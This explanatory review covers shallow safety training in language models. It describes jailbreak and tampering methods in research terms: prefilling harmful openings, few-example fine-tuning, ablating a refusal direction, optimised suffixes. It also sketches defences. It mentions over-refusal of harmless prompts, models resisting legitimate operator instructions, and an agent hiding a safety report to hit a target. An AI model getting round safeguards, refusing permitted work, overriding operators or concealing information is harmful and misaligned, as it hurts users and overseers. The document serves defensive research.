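# Research priorities implied by the shallowness of current safety training

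## What shallow safety training is and how it was found

Shallow safety training makes a language model behave safely through a small change that attackers can bypass, later training can undo, and that may not carry over to new situations. A model trained this way may still do well on safety tests because it refuses plain requests for help with a crime. But someone can often get that help by writing the first few words of the model's reply or training it a little further. Researchers have measured this weakness in many widely used models since 2023, but they disagree about how to respond. Some want to train safety more deeply into the model, some want to change the text it first learns from, and others would rather focus on protections around the model or on preventing attackers from obtaining the model itself.

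### How developers build an assistant

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words; several models split "can't" into "can" and "'t". Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, so each token in a reply depends on the ones before it. The probabilities come from the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

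In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Some developers add midtraining, a shorter stage on selected or synthetic documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question about locks, a base model might answer it, or might write three more questions in the style of an internet forum.

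Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights to make a set of example replies more probable. Preference training uses comparisons between replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for the kind of reply people preferred, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one, without a separate reward. Most safety training happens during post-training, when developers include harmful requests among the examples and teach the model to refuse them.

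Fine-tuning is also the general name for further training on a smaller dataset, and customers do it to adapt a finished assistant to their own work. Meta releases its Llama models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and change them. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo closed, so customers could use it only through the company's service. They could still fine-tune it by uploading a dataset, and OpenAI then trained a copy of the model on that data and gave them access to the result.

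### Refusals that wear away

An early sign of trouble was that fine-tuning a model on harmless data, as a customer might, made it give harmful answers more often. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary, harmless datasets. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, thirty in each of eleven categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5, the most harmful score. One pass over Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions and answers, raised that rate from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2-7b-Chat. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless dataset, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively.

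Deliberate attacks did far more damage. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another ten examples contained nothing toxic and only taught the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent, but ten passes over them raised the rate from 0% to 87.3%. Llama-2-7b-Chat reached 50.0% after ten harmful examples and five updates to its weights. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make these models safe, and Qi and colleagues inferred from the mismatch that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes". They had not yet shown where in the model's behaviour those changes lay. They could only suggest that harmless datasets weakened safety because the model forgets its earlier training or because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

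### The first few tokens

The following year, a team again led by Xiangyu Qi of Princeton University argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its reply. The argument concerns token depth, which is how far into a reply safety training still changes which words the model is likely to produce. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue, published the final version in 2025.

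Other researchers had noticed that the differences between base models and assistants fade as a text gets longer, though mostly outside the context of safety. The new work connected this pattern to refusals and known attacks. It used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each in a base version and a finished assistant version. It used these models because, among open models, their safety training seemed closest to that of leading proprietary systems.

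The researchers first looked at how refusals open. On the same benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the Llama assistant began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma assistant began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". So the researchers wrote a refusal opening for the base models, which had received no safety training, and let them continue from it.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmfulness rate, Llama-2-7B | Harmfulness rate, Gemma-7B |
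|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The finished assistants scored 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) with no help, so five or so words brought a base model to about the same level. This works because a refusal in ordinary writing leads to more refusal, a pattern the base model learned in pretraining. The test shows that a developer could take a shortcut and make a base model look safe by changing only the probabilities of its opening words. It does not yet show that real safety training works this way.

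For that the team compared each assistant with its base model, token by token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Let $x$ be a harmful request and $y$ a harmful answer to it, and let $y_{<k}$ stand for the answer's tokens before position $k$. Both models receive the request and those tokens, and each gives its probabilities for the next token. The divergence at position $k$ is

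$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ gives the assistant's probabilities and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ the base model's. If the two models agree completely, $D_k$ is zero. Suppose, to take an invented case with only two possible tokens, that the base model opens its reply with "Step" 90% of the time and with "I" 10% of the time, while safety training has moved the assistant to 1% and 99%. The divergence is then about 2.2 (in natural logarithms). If both models stand at 90 and 10 again twenty tokens later, it has dropped to nothing.

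The harmful answers came from a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards the researchers had already removed. In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the assistant's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training. This is stronger evidence than the prefix test because it measures the effect of developers' training. The comparison is hard to repeat on closed models, since it requires the probabilities of both the base model and the assistant, which their makers do not generally offer.

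An attacker can exploit this pattern by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, rising to 51.5% with ten tokens and 57.0% with forty. (Researchers call the same measure the attack success rate when there is an attack.) Two other, quite different attacks fit the same explanation. One searches for a string of characters to add to the request that will make the model begin with something like "Sure, here is"; it succeeded on 36.5% of the benchmark. The other varies the randomness of token selection and samples replies until one doesn't open with a refusal; it succeeded on 54.9%.

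### Six steps of fine-tuning

The 2024 work also examined why so little fine-tuning has such a large effect, a question the 2023 results had left open. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers and examined the model every few gradient steps (updates of the weights). The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

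The token-by-token record shows why the attack works so quickly. The worse the model predicts the training text, the larger the update. Safety training suppresses the openings of harmful answers, so a safety-trained model predicts them very badly, and the first tokens produce much larger gradients than later ones. The attack therefore has its largest effect at the few positions where the safety behaviour is concentrated, and the model's probabilities there moved away from their starting point within a handful of steps.

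Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but how much depends heavily on the data and the model, and the effect varies more than the 2023 figures suggest. In the same paper, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of chat conversations raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it on database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on school mathematics problems raised it to only 3.3%. The rate for Gemma's assistant model barely changed with any of the three datasets and never exceeded 2.9%.

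Two remedies reduced the success of attacks. One teaches a model to refuse partway through a harmful answer, and the other limits changes to the model's opening tokens during fine-tuning. These results support the view that token depth is a cause of the weakness and not just correlated with it.

### Why ordinary training rewards the shortcut

A harmful answer $h$ needs both a first token $h_1$ and everything after it, $h_{>1}$, so its probability is a product:

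$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

The probability that a model writes a full harmful answer is the probability that it begins one multiplied by the probability that it continues one already begun. Training can bring this product to zero by changing only the first factor. If the second factor stays at 1, the model will finish any harmful answer that somebody else begins. Testers who only send plain requests and read the replies cannot distinguish this model from one that would stop partway through.

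Standard post-training does little to change how a model continues after a harmful opening. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to copy replies that people have written, and, as Qi and colleagues observe, it is unnatural to write a reply that starts giving instructions for a bomb and then breaks off to refuse. RLHF scores replies that the model itself produces, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so RLHF rarely penalizes the text that would follow one.

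*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why the later tokens of a refusal contribute little to the weight updates in safety training. Autoregressive consistency is a model's tendency to continue in whatever direction the text has already taken. After "I cannot fulfill", a base model predicts the rest of a refusal quite well without any safety training, so there is little error left to correct. If the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then at the start of training the gradient of its predicted probabilities at that position is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant that limits how strongly the model's raw scores respond to its weights. The paper extends this result to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

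Lyu and colleagues' measurements support the tendency more than the theorem. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rises sharply after the first few positions of a reply, for both refusals and harmful answers. But the theorem assumes probabilities near 1. They defend values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended language, and call the data a soft counterpart of their assumption. At 0.5, however, the formula allows a gradient as large as $C$, which rules out practically nothing.

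*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the concentration on early positions to the left-to-right loss that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO share. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appears in models that do not write from left to right. *A2D* (2025) adapted the per-token comparison to LLaDA-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5, which are diffusion language models that start from a blank reply and fill in its positions in varying order. Their divergence from the base model was high in the earliest steps and soon faded, regardless of the order used.

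### What later work finds in newer models

The prefilling result has largely held up in newer, larger models than Llama-2 and the first Gemma. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful openings of up to thousands of tokens and searched the next fifty tokens for a refusal. With 25 supplied tokens, refusal rates fell from close to 100% to below 10%, including in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The rate for Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. The test recognises refusals by set phrases, so it misses a model that refuses in different words, but this is unlikely to explain so large a drop. A simple classifier could still detect from the models' internal states that the text in progress was harmful, so the problem seems to be that the models don't act on that information.

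*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) identified the tokens most closely tied to safety in newer Llama and Gemma assistants. The top ten for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct include "I", "can", "'t", "fulfill", "request" and "assist", which are pieces of a stock refusal.

Fine-tuning also remains effective. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, including base models and specially defended ones. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. Early trials on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone offered no protection. Harmless fine-tuning still raised harmfulness, though much less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after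 it, against 0.85 after malicious training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after training on the same school mathematics problems that had barely affected the older models.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, make it less clear where a reply begins. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, point out that such a model may refuse in its final answer after its working has revealed harmful details. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions of a model does not have to peak early. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before committing to a response, and the divergence spreads across that assessment. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) likewise reports that changing the order of training examples strengthened the suppression of unsafe text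 well beyond the opening.

"Shallow" can also refer to things other than token depth. Qi and colleagues (2024) named the ability to keep safety properties through later adaptation as another kind of depth. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, ask how few of a model's internal components a refusal depends on.

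## What kind of depth is missing, and why that matters

Researchers call safety training shallow for at least four reasons: it may change only the first tokens of a reply, depend on a few of the model's internal components, be undone by a little further training, or fail to carry over to situations unlike those in the training data. A model can have one of these weaknesses without the others, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest, but people often treat them as one problem. For instance, *Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 paper on pretraining, lists evidence about first tokens, safety-critical neurons and ten-example fine-tuning attacks together, and concludes that post-training alignment is "fundamentally shallow".

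### Four senses of "shallow"

Each sense of depth has its own test. Testers measure token depth by writing the start of a harmful answer and checking whether the model stops. They measure concentration by removing or altering one part of the model and checking whether it still refuses, and durability by training the model further and repeating the safety test. They measure generalisation by putting the model in situations its safety training did not cover.

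Generalisation is the hardest kind of depth to measure because nobody can list every situation that training missed. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) treats this as a problem in learning theory. The standard theory, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, studies how well a learner performs on one kind of example, scored in one way, after seeing a sample. In the paper's version, Aligned-PAC, the learner instead sees a sample of requirements, each made up of a way of scoring behaviour, a set of situations and an acceptable level of error. The paper studies how many requirements a learner must see before it also does well on the ones it hasn't seen. Somebody still has to specify the whole family of requirements, and any guarantee depends on how well that family represents what the developer wants.

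### Refusal in a few components

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. Researchers treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per number and look for directions in that space that correspond to a behaviour.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found such a direction for refusal in 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted the average residual stream for the harmless ones from the average for the harmful ones. This gave a candidate direction for each layer and each token position after the instruction, and they kept the candidate that worked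 best on separate examples. If $\hat{r}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and $x$ is the residual stream at some point in the model, then

$$x'=x-\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

removes the part of $x$ that lies along $\hat{r}$ and leaves everything else alone. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing after this change. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. One Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

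Anyone with the weights can make the removal permanent by editing the matrices that write to the residual stream, which requires no harmful examples or further training. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of attacks, the edit succeeded 78% to 84% of the time against three Qwen models. Llama-2 models held up better with their default system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation. Against the largest Llama-2 model, the edit succeeded on only 4.4% of requests with this prompt but 62.9% without it, and an attacker who runs the model can leave the prompt out.

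Later work suggests that describing refusal as "a single direction" is too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed, although adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews evidence that families of directions can control refusal. It also describes experiments that separate recognising harm from refusing. Under some jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), a model still represents the request as harmful but answers anyway. These findings don't help a defender much, because an attacker needs only one direction that works.

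### How the training method changes the result

Arditi and colleagues studied finished models, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained their own to find out whether the training method affects which components a refusal depends on. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added written reasoning before each safety decision. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) used pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

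These are the results for Gemma-2-9B. The first two columns of figures give the success rates of two sets of jailbreaks, and the last gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

| Training of Gemma-2-9B | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
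| Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |

ORPO was the best defence, but the resulting model refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts. For each method, the rate of such refusals also varied between models. In Llama, it was higher after reasoning-augmented training (42.8%) than after ORPO (34.4%).

The researchers wanted refusal to be spread over many components, safety that a developer can strengthen without damaging the model's abilities, and behaviour that a small, local edit can correct. They concluded that no method achieved all three. After supervised fine-tuning, one attention head in Llama (a component that moves information between tokens) had a dominant effect on refusal. Pushing the same model towards refusal by adding a refusal direction cut its score on general knowledge questions from 35.5% to zero. Training Gemma with ORPO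 spread refusal evenly over its components, but adjusting a single attention head then failed to correct its excessive refusals. Gemma with reasoning-augmented training came closest to meeting all three goals. Pushing it towards refusal reduced the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points and left its knowledge score fairly stable. However, its refusals still depended unevenly on a few components, and writing out the reasoning takes more computation for each answer.

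Nguyen and colleagues call this a trilemma, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They count ORPO's refusals of harmless prompts as a failure to separate safety from ability, yet Gemma with ORPO kept its knowledge score when they adjusted it. The extra computation needed to write out reasoning is not one of their three properties. They tested only one model size per family and left out online preference training, in which a model learns from replies it generates during training. In a repeat run, one model's responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

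Two of the properties conflict in a more basic way. If a developer can correct a refusal with a small edit, an attacker who has the weights can probably remove it with one. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals with an edit of this kind. So whether concentration is a defect depends partly on who has access to the weights.

### Deep in one sense, shallow in another

The clearest example comes from experiments by Qi and colleagues in 2024. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse partway through a harmful answer, after as many as 100 tokens. This cut the success rate of attacks that prefilled forty tokens of a harmful answer from 57.0% to 4.5%. But after they fine-tuned the new model on 100 harmful examples, attacks succeeded 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original model after the same fine-tuning. A small dataset could still undo most of the safety training, even though it now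 reached much further into the reply.

Durability can also improve without any gain in token depth. When the team limited changes to the original model's first five output tokens during the same harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded only 4.6% of the time, even though the limit did not extend the refusal beyond its opening. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can impose this limit, but someone who has downloaded the weights will leave it out.

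*ShallowDefend* deliberately concentrates safety in the decision the model makes before it replies. In its tests, that decision controlled the rest of the reply, and repeated sampling no longer got around it. This is useful if attackers can't change the decision, but an attacker who can write part of the model's output could presumably write the decision too.

Some trained behaviour is hard to remove. *Beyond Safe Data* cites experiments in which backdoors implanted by researchers, hidden behaviours that appear when the input contains a trigger, survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and training against attacks. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) found that models sometimes stick to a trained decision when a legitimate operator instructs them otherwise, and that fine-tuning can make this worse. The same model may therefore be too easy to change in some respects and too hard in others.

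Different kinds of depth can also improve together. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits improved a model's results on a wide range of alignment tests. The model also resisted prompts designed to steer it towards harm better than a comparison model trained with the same amount of compute did. These are gains in breadth and in resistance to pressure, but researchers had to measure each to know that both had improved.

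### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis sounds similar but concerns where a model's abilities come from. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. By "alignment" they meant turning a base model into a helpful assistant, and safety was a small part of that.

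To test the idea, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies. Human judges found its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It did worse when the malicious intent was implicit, a small example of safety training failing to generalise.

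The hypothesis has critics, partly because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. Some point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with far more than 1,000 post-training examples. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies showed only that superficial methods can achieve some alignment, and did not measure how much of alignment is superficial.

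Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, give a more exact version. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that can use the model and reach that score:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

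The program can contain training examples, changed parameters or a prompt, so the definition covers several kinds of evidence that had seemed unrelated. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one. Nobody can compute the exact length of the shortest program, but any program that works gives an upper limit. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance.

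This hypothesis concerns how little a developer must add to a pretrained model. It could be true even if safety training were robust, since thirteen examples might in principle create a refusal that ten thousand could not remove. It could also be false even if refusals were easy to undo. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they use "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety research, and they tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusal. Still, their measure suggests a way to think about durability, as the length of the shortest program that makes a safety-trained model answer harmful requests. The ten-example attacks and the single refusal direction both suggest that this program is very short. If pretraining does supply nearly all of a model's knowledge, any hazardous knowledge acquired there remains available once the refusals are gone.

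### From the finding to a research priority

Qi and colleagues concluded from their measurements that future safety training should go more than a few tokens deep. An argument from a finding like theirs to a research priority needs four premises:

1. Current safety training is shallow in some particular sense, S.
2. Shallowness in sense S leads to serious harm under a particular threat model, T.
3. A particular response, R, supplies the missing depth or makes it unnecessary.
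4. R is the best use of the next unit of research effort.

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, and with what access and resources. The finding that safety training is shallow supports only the first premise, and only for the sense of "shallow" and the models that researchers measured, so someone could accept every measurement of token depth and still reject the conclusion.

The second premise needs evidence about real-world harm. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues judged that the consequences of a successful attack on a chat assistant were still modest, but expected misuse to become much more serious as models gained the ability to act. Nguyen and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 and attacks on Mexican government agencies in early 2026. By their account, the attackers got past the safeguards of systems such as Claude Code and GPT-4.1 through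 role play or by persistently reframing their requests. These cases are good evidence that failed safeguards can matter, but weaker evidence about any one kind of shallowness, because the attackers neither retrained the models nor edited their components, and deeper refusals might not have stopped them.

To support the third premise, researchers need to test the response against the same threat. Training a model to refuse partway through an answer works well against an attacker who writes the opening of the answer, but much less well against one who fine-tunes the model on harmful data. A response may also work without making the safety training deeper. If a developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can't retrain the model, however fragile its safety training is.

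The fourth premise is a comparison between methods, so no experiment on a single method can establish it. A method that works may still be a poor priority if it is very expensive, if companies would develop it anyway, or if another method would prevent more harm.

S and T also have to keep the same meaning throughout an argument. Their meaning shifts if the argument starts from measurements of first tokens, cites the damage done by fine-tuning, and then recommends longer refusals.

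### Three test cases

Suppose first that someone uses a closed service to seek help with a crime. They can send prompts and try again when one fails, but they can't edit the model's components. Generalisation to unfamiliar ways of asking matters here, and so does token depth, particularly if the service lets users write the start of a reply. Durability matters only if the service offers fine-tuning, in which case the company can inspect the data and control the training method.

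A person who holds the weights has far more freedom. They can train the model on harmful examples, remove a refusal direction or delete the system prompt without anyone seeing, and if one method fails, they can try another. Even a refusal that reaches thousands of tokens into a reply is an obstacle to them only if it is also hard to remove, so durability and concentration matter most. The model's knowledge matters too, because that is what they are trying to get.

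The last case involves no attacker. An autonomous agent managing a company's purchases finds that it can meet its savings target by withholding a safety report about a supplier. Nobody has asked it to do anything harmful, so there is no request to refuse. Its developers trained it to turn down dangerous questions and never thought of this situation. Researchers study such choices under the name agentic misalignment. The agent's behaviour depends on whether its training generalised, and a test that supplies the first forty tokens of a bomb recipe gives very little information about that.

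## Training objectives that reach past the first words of a reply

The most direct response to shallow token depth is to train the later tokens as well. Since 2024, researchers have taught models to abandon a harmful answer midway, altered the internal states that lead to harmful text, and made models state a safety decision before they reply. These methods block most prefilling attacks on the models tested. They protect much less against someone who retrains the model, and some of them make the model refuse many more harmless requests.

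### Teaching a model to turn back

Ordinary safety data pairs a harmful request with a refusal. Qi and colleagues put the start of a harmful answer between the two and called the result a safety recovery example. Let $x$ be the request, $h_{\le k}$ the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and $r$ a refusal. They fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat to minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim P_k}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\right]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\right]$$

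where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training data. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to refuse after $k$ harmful tokens. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random length from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with replies $y'$ that the original model wrote, so it discourages changes to the model's normal answers. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.2, and the safety dataset $D_H$ held only 256 examples.

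Suppose someone asks how to break into a house and the harmful answer begins "Step 1: Find a window". If the training text keeps the first $k = 4$ tokens of that answer, it might read "Step 1: Find I cannot fulfill your request." The loss counts only the refusal. For illustration, say the model at first gives "I" a probability of 0.0001 after "Find", for a loss of about 9.2. The later words of the refusal are already predictable, so most of the training signal comes from the switch from "Find" to "I". Varying $k$ teaches the model to make that switch at many depths. If training raises the probability of "I" to 0.9, its loss drops to about 0.1, and someone who supplies those four tokens will get a refusal about nine times in ten.

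Recovery training also helped against attacks that it had not used as examples.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 20 tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Optimised suffix, 330-request benchmark | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, 330-request benchmark | 54.9% | 11.3% |
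| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

Suffixes found by automated search remained the most effective attack. Qi and colleagues could not repeat Meta's safety training from scratch, so they don't know how well recovery examples would work as part of it.

A later method tries to find the tokens that safety training missed. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, argue that the training signal weakens at later positions and leaves the base model's preferences in place there. They look for "base-favored tokens", which the base model considers more probable than the assistant does, and train a copy of the assistant with the loss

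$$L=\text{KL}(\text{student},\text{teacher})+\alpha_{\text{adaptive}}\,\lambda\sum_{v\in M}z_v^2$$

The student is the copy in training, $z_v$ is its raw score for token $v$, and $M$ contains the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly compared with the assistant. The second term pushes the student's scores for the tokens in $M$ towards zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha_{\text{adaptive}}$ rises with the number of base-favoured tokens. The teacher's scores are 1.2 times the assistant's minus 0.2 times the base model's, so the teacher goes slightly further than the assistant in the direction that safety training took.

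This cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The paper compares the method with recovery examples only on Llama-2, where the two did about equally well, with attack success rates of 0.5% and 0.8%.

The diagnosis is less convincing than the results. Because probabilities add up to one, any two models that differ will each give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. Most of the tokens that the base model favored were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. Bach and colleagues reduced the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2% by lowering these tokens' scores while the model writes. But this pushes the model away from its base version in general, so it doesn't establish that unfinished learning about those particular tokens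 caused the weakness.

### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

The second remedy from Qi and colleagues leaves the safety training as it is and changes how a developer fine-tunes the model afterwards. For a customer's request $x$ and example reply $y$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

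The fraction compares the probability that the model now gives to token $y_t$ with the probability it gave before fine-tuning. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ controls how tightly the loss holds position $t$ to its starting point. When $\beta_t$ is close to zero, this is almost the same as ordinary fine-tuning. In general, it multiplies the ordinary update at each position by

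$$w_t=2\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

Each token's weight starts at 1 and shrinks as fine-tuning makes the token more probable. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as probable, its weight is about 0.02 if it is one of the second through fifth tokens, but 0.89 if it comes later.

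With Gemma's assistant, the constraint reduced the attack success rate after training on 100 harmful examples from 81.6% to 1.9%. With Llama-2, it reduced the rate from 79.5% to 8.1% for examples that teach the model to call itself an obedient agent, and from 90.9% to 10.9% for attacks that use a hidden trigger phrase. Llama-2 could still learn most of what a customer wanted, although its accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without the constraint. With $\beta_t$ set to 2 at every position, harmful training hardly worked, but mathematics accuracy fell to 2.1%.

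Some of the protection came from warm-up, a much simpler change in which updates start very small and grow over the first ten steps. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on harmless chat summaries, warm-up alone cut the attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8%, while the constraint alone left it at 23.1%. With harmful data, the constraint mattered more. Warm-up alone left the rate at 89.4%, the constraint alone brought it down to 29.1%, and the two together brought it down to 4.6%.

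Their explanation for the harmless case is that the assistant usually opens with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the customer's examples begin with the answer. This mismatch makes the first updates unusually large, and they may disturb refusals in the same opening words. Consistent with this, most of the damage from the chat summaries had occurred within ten steps.

### Changing or reading internal states

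The circuit breaker method acts on a model's internal states instead of teaching it what to write. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) reasoned that many different attacks must lead the model through similar states before it can produce harmful text. If training prevents those states from leading to harmful text, defenders need not anticipate every attack.

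They trained small additions to the model's weights on two sets of text. One held harmful answers, often without the requests, so that the model would not enter a refusing state instead. The other held ordinary conversations and, for Llama-3, some refusals. With $a$ for the original model's internal state and $b$ for the new model's, the loss is

$$L=c_s\max\bigl(0,\cos(a_s,b_s)\bigr)+c_r\lVert a_r-b_r\rVert_2$$

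The subscript $s$ marks harmful text, and $r$ marks text on which the model should not change. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term turns the states for harmful text away from their original direction. The second term keeps the states for $r$ text where they were. Training starts with nearly all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both.

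Across nine attacks and plain requests, the average success rate against Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the success rate of prefilling fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's conversation quality score barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10.

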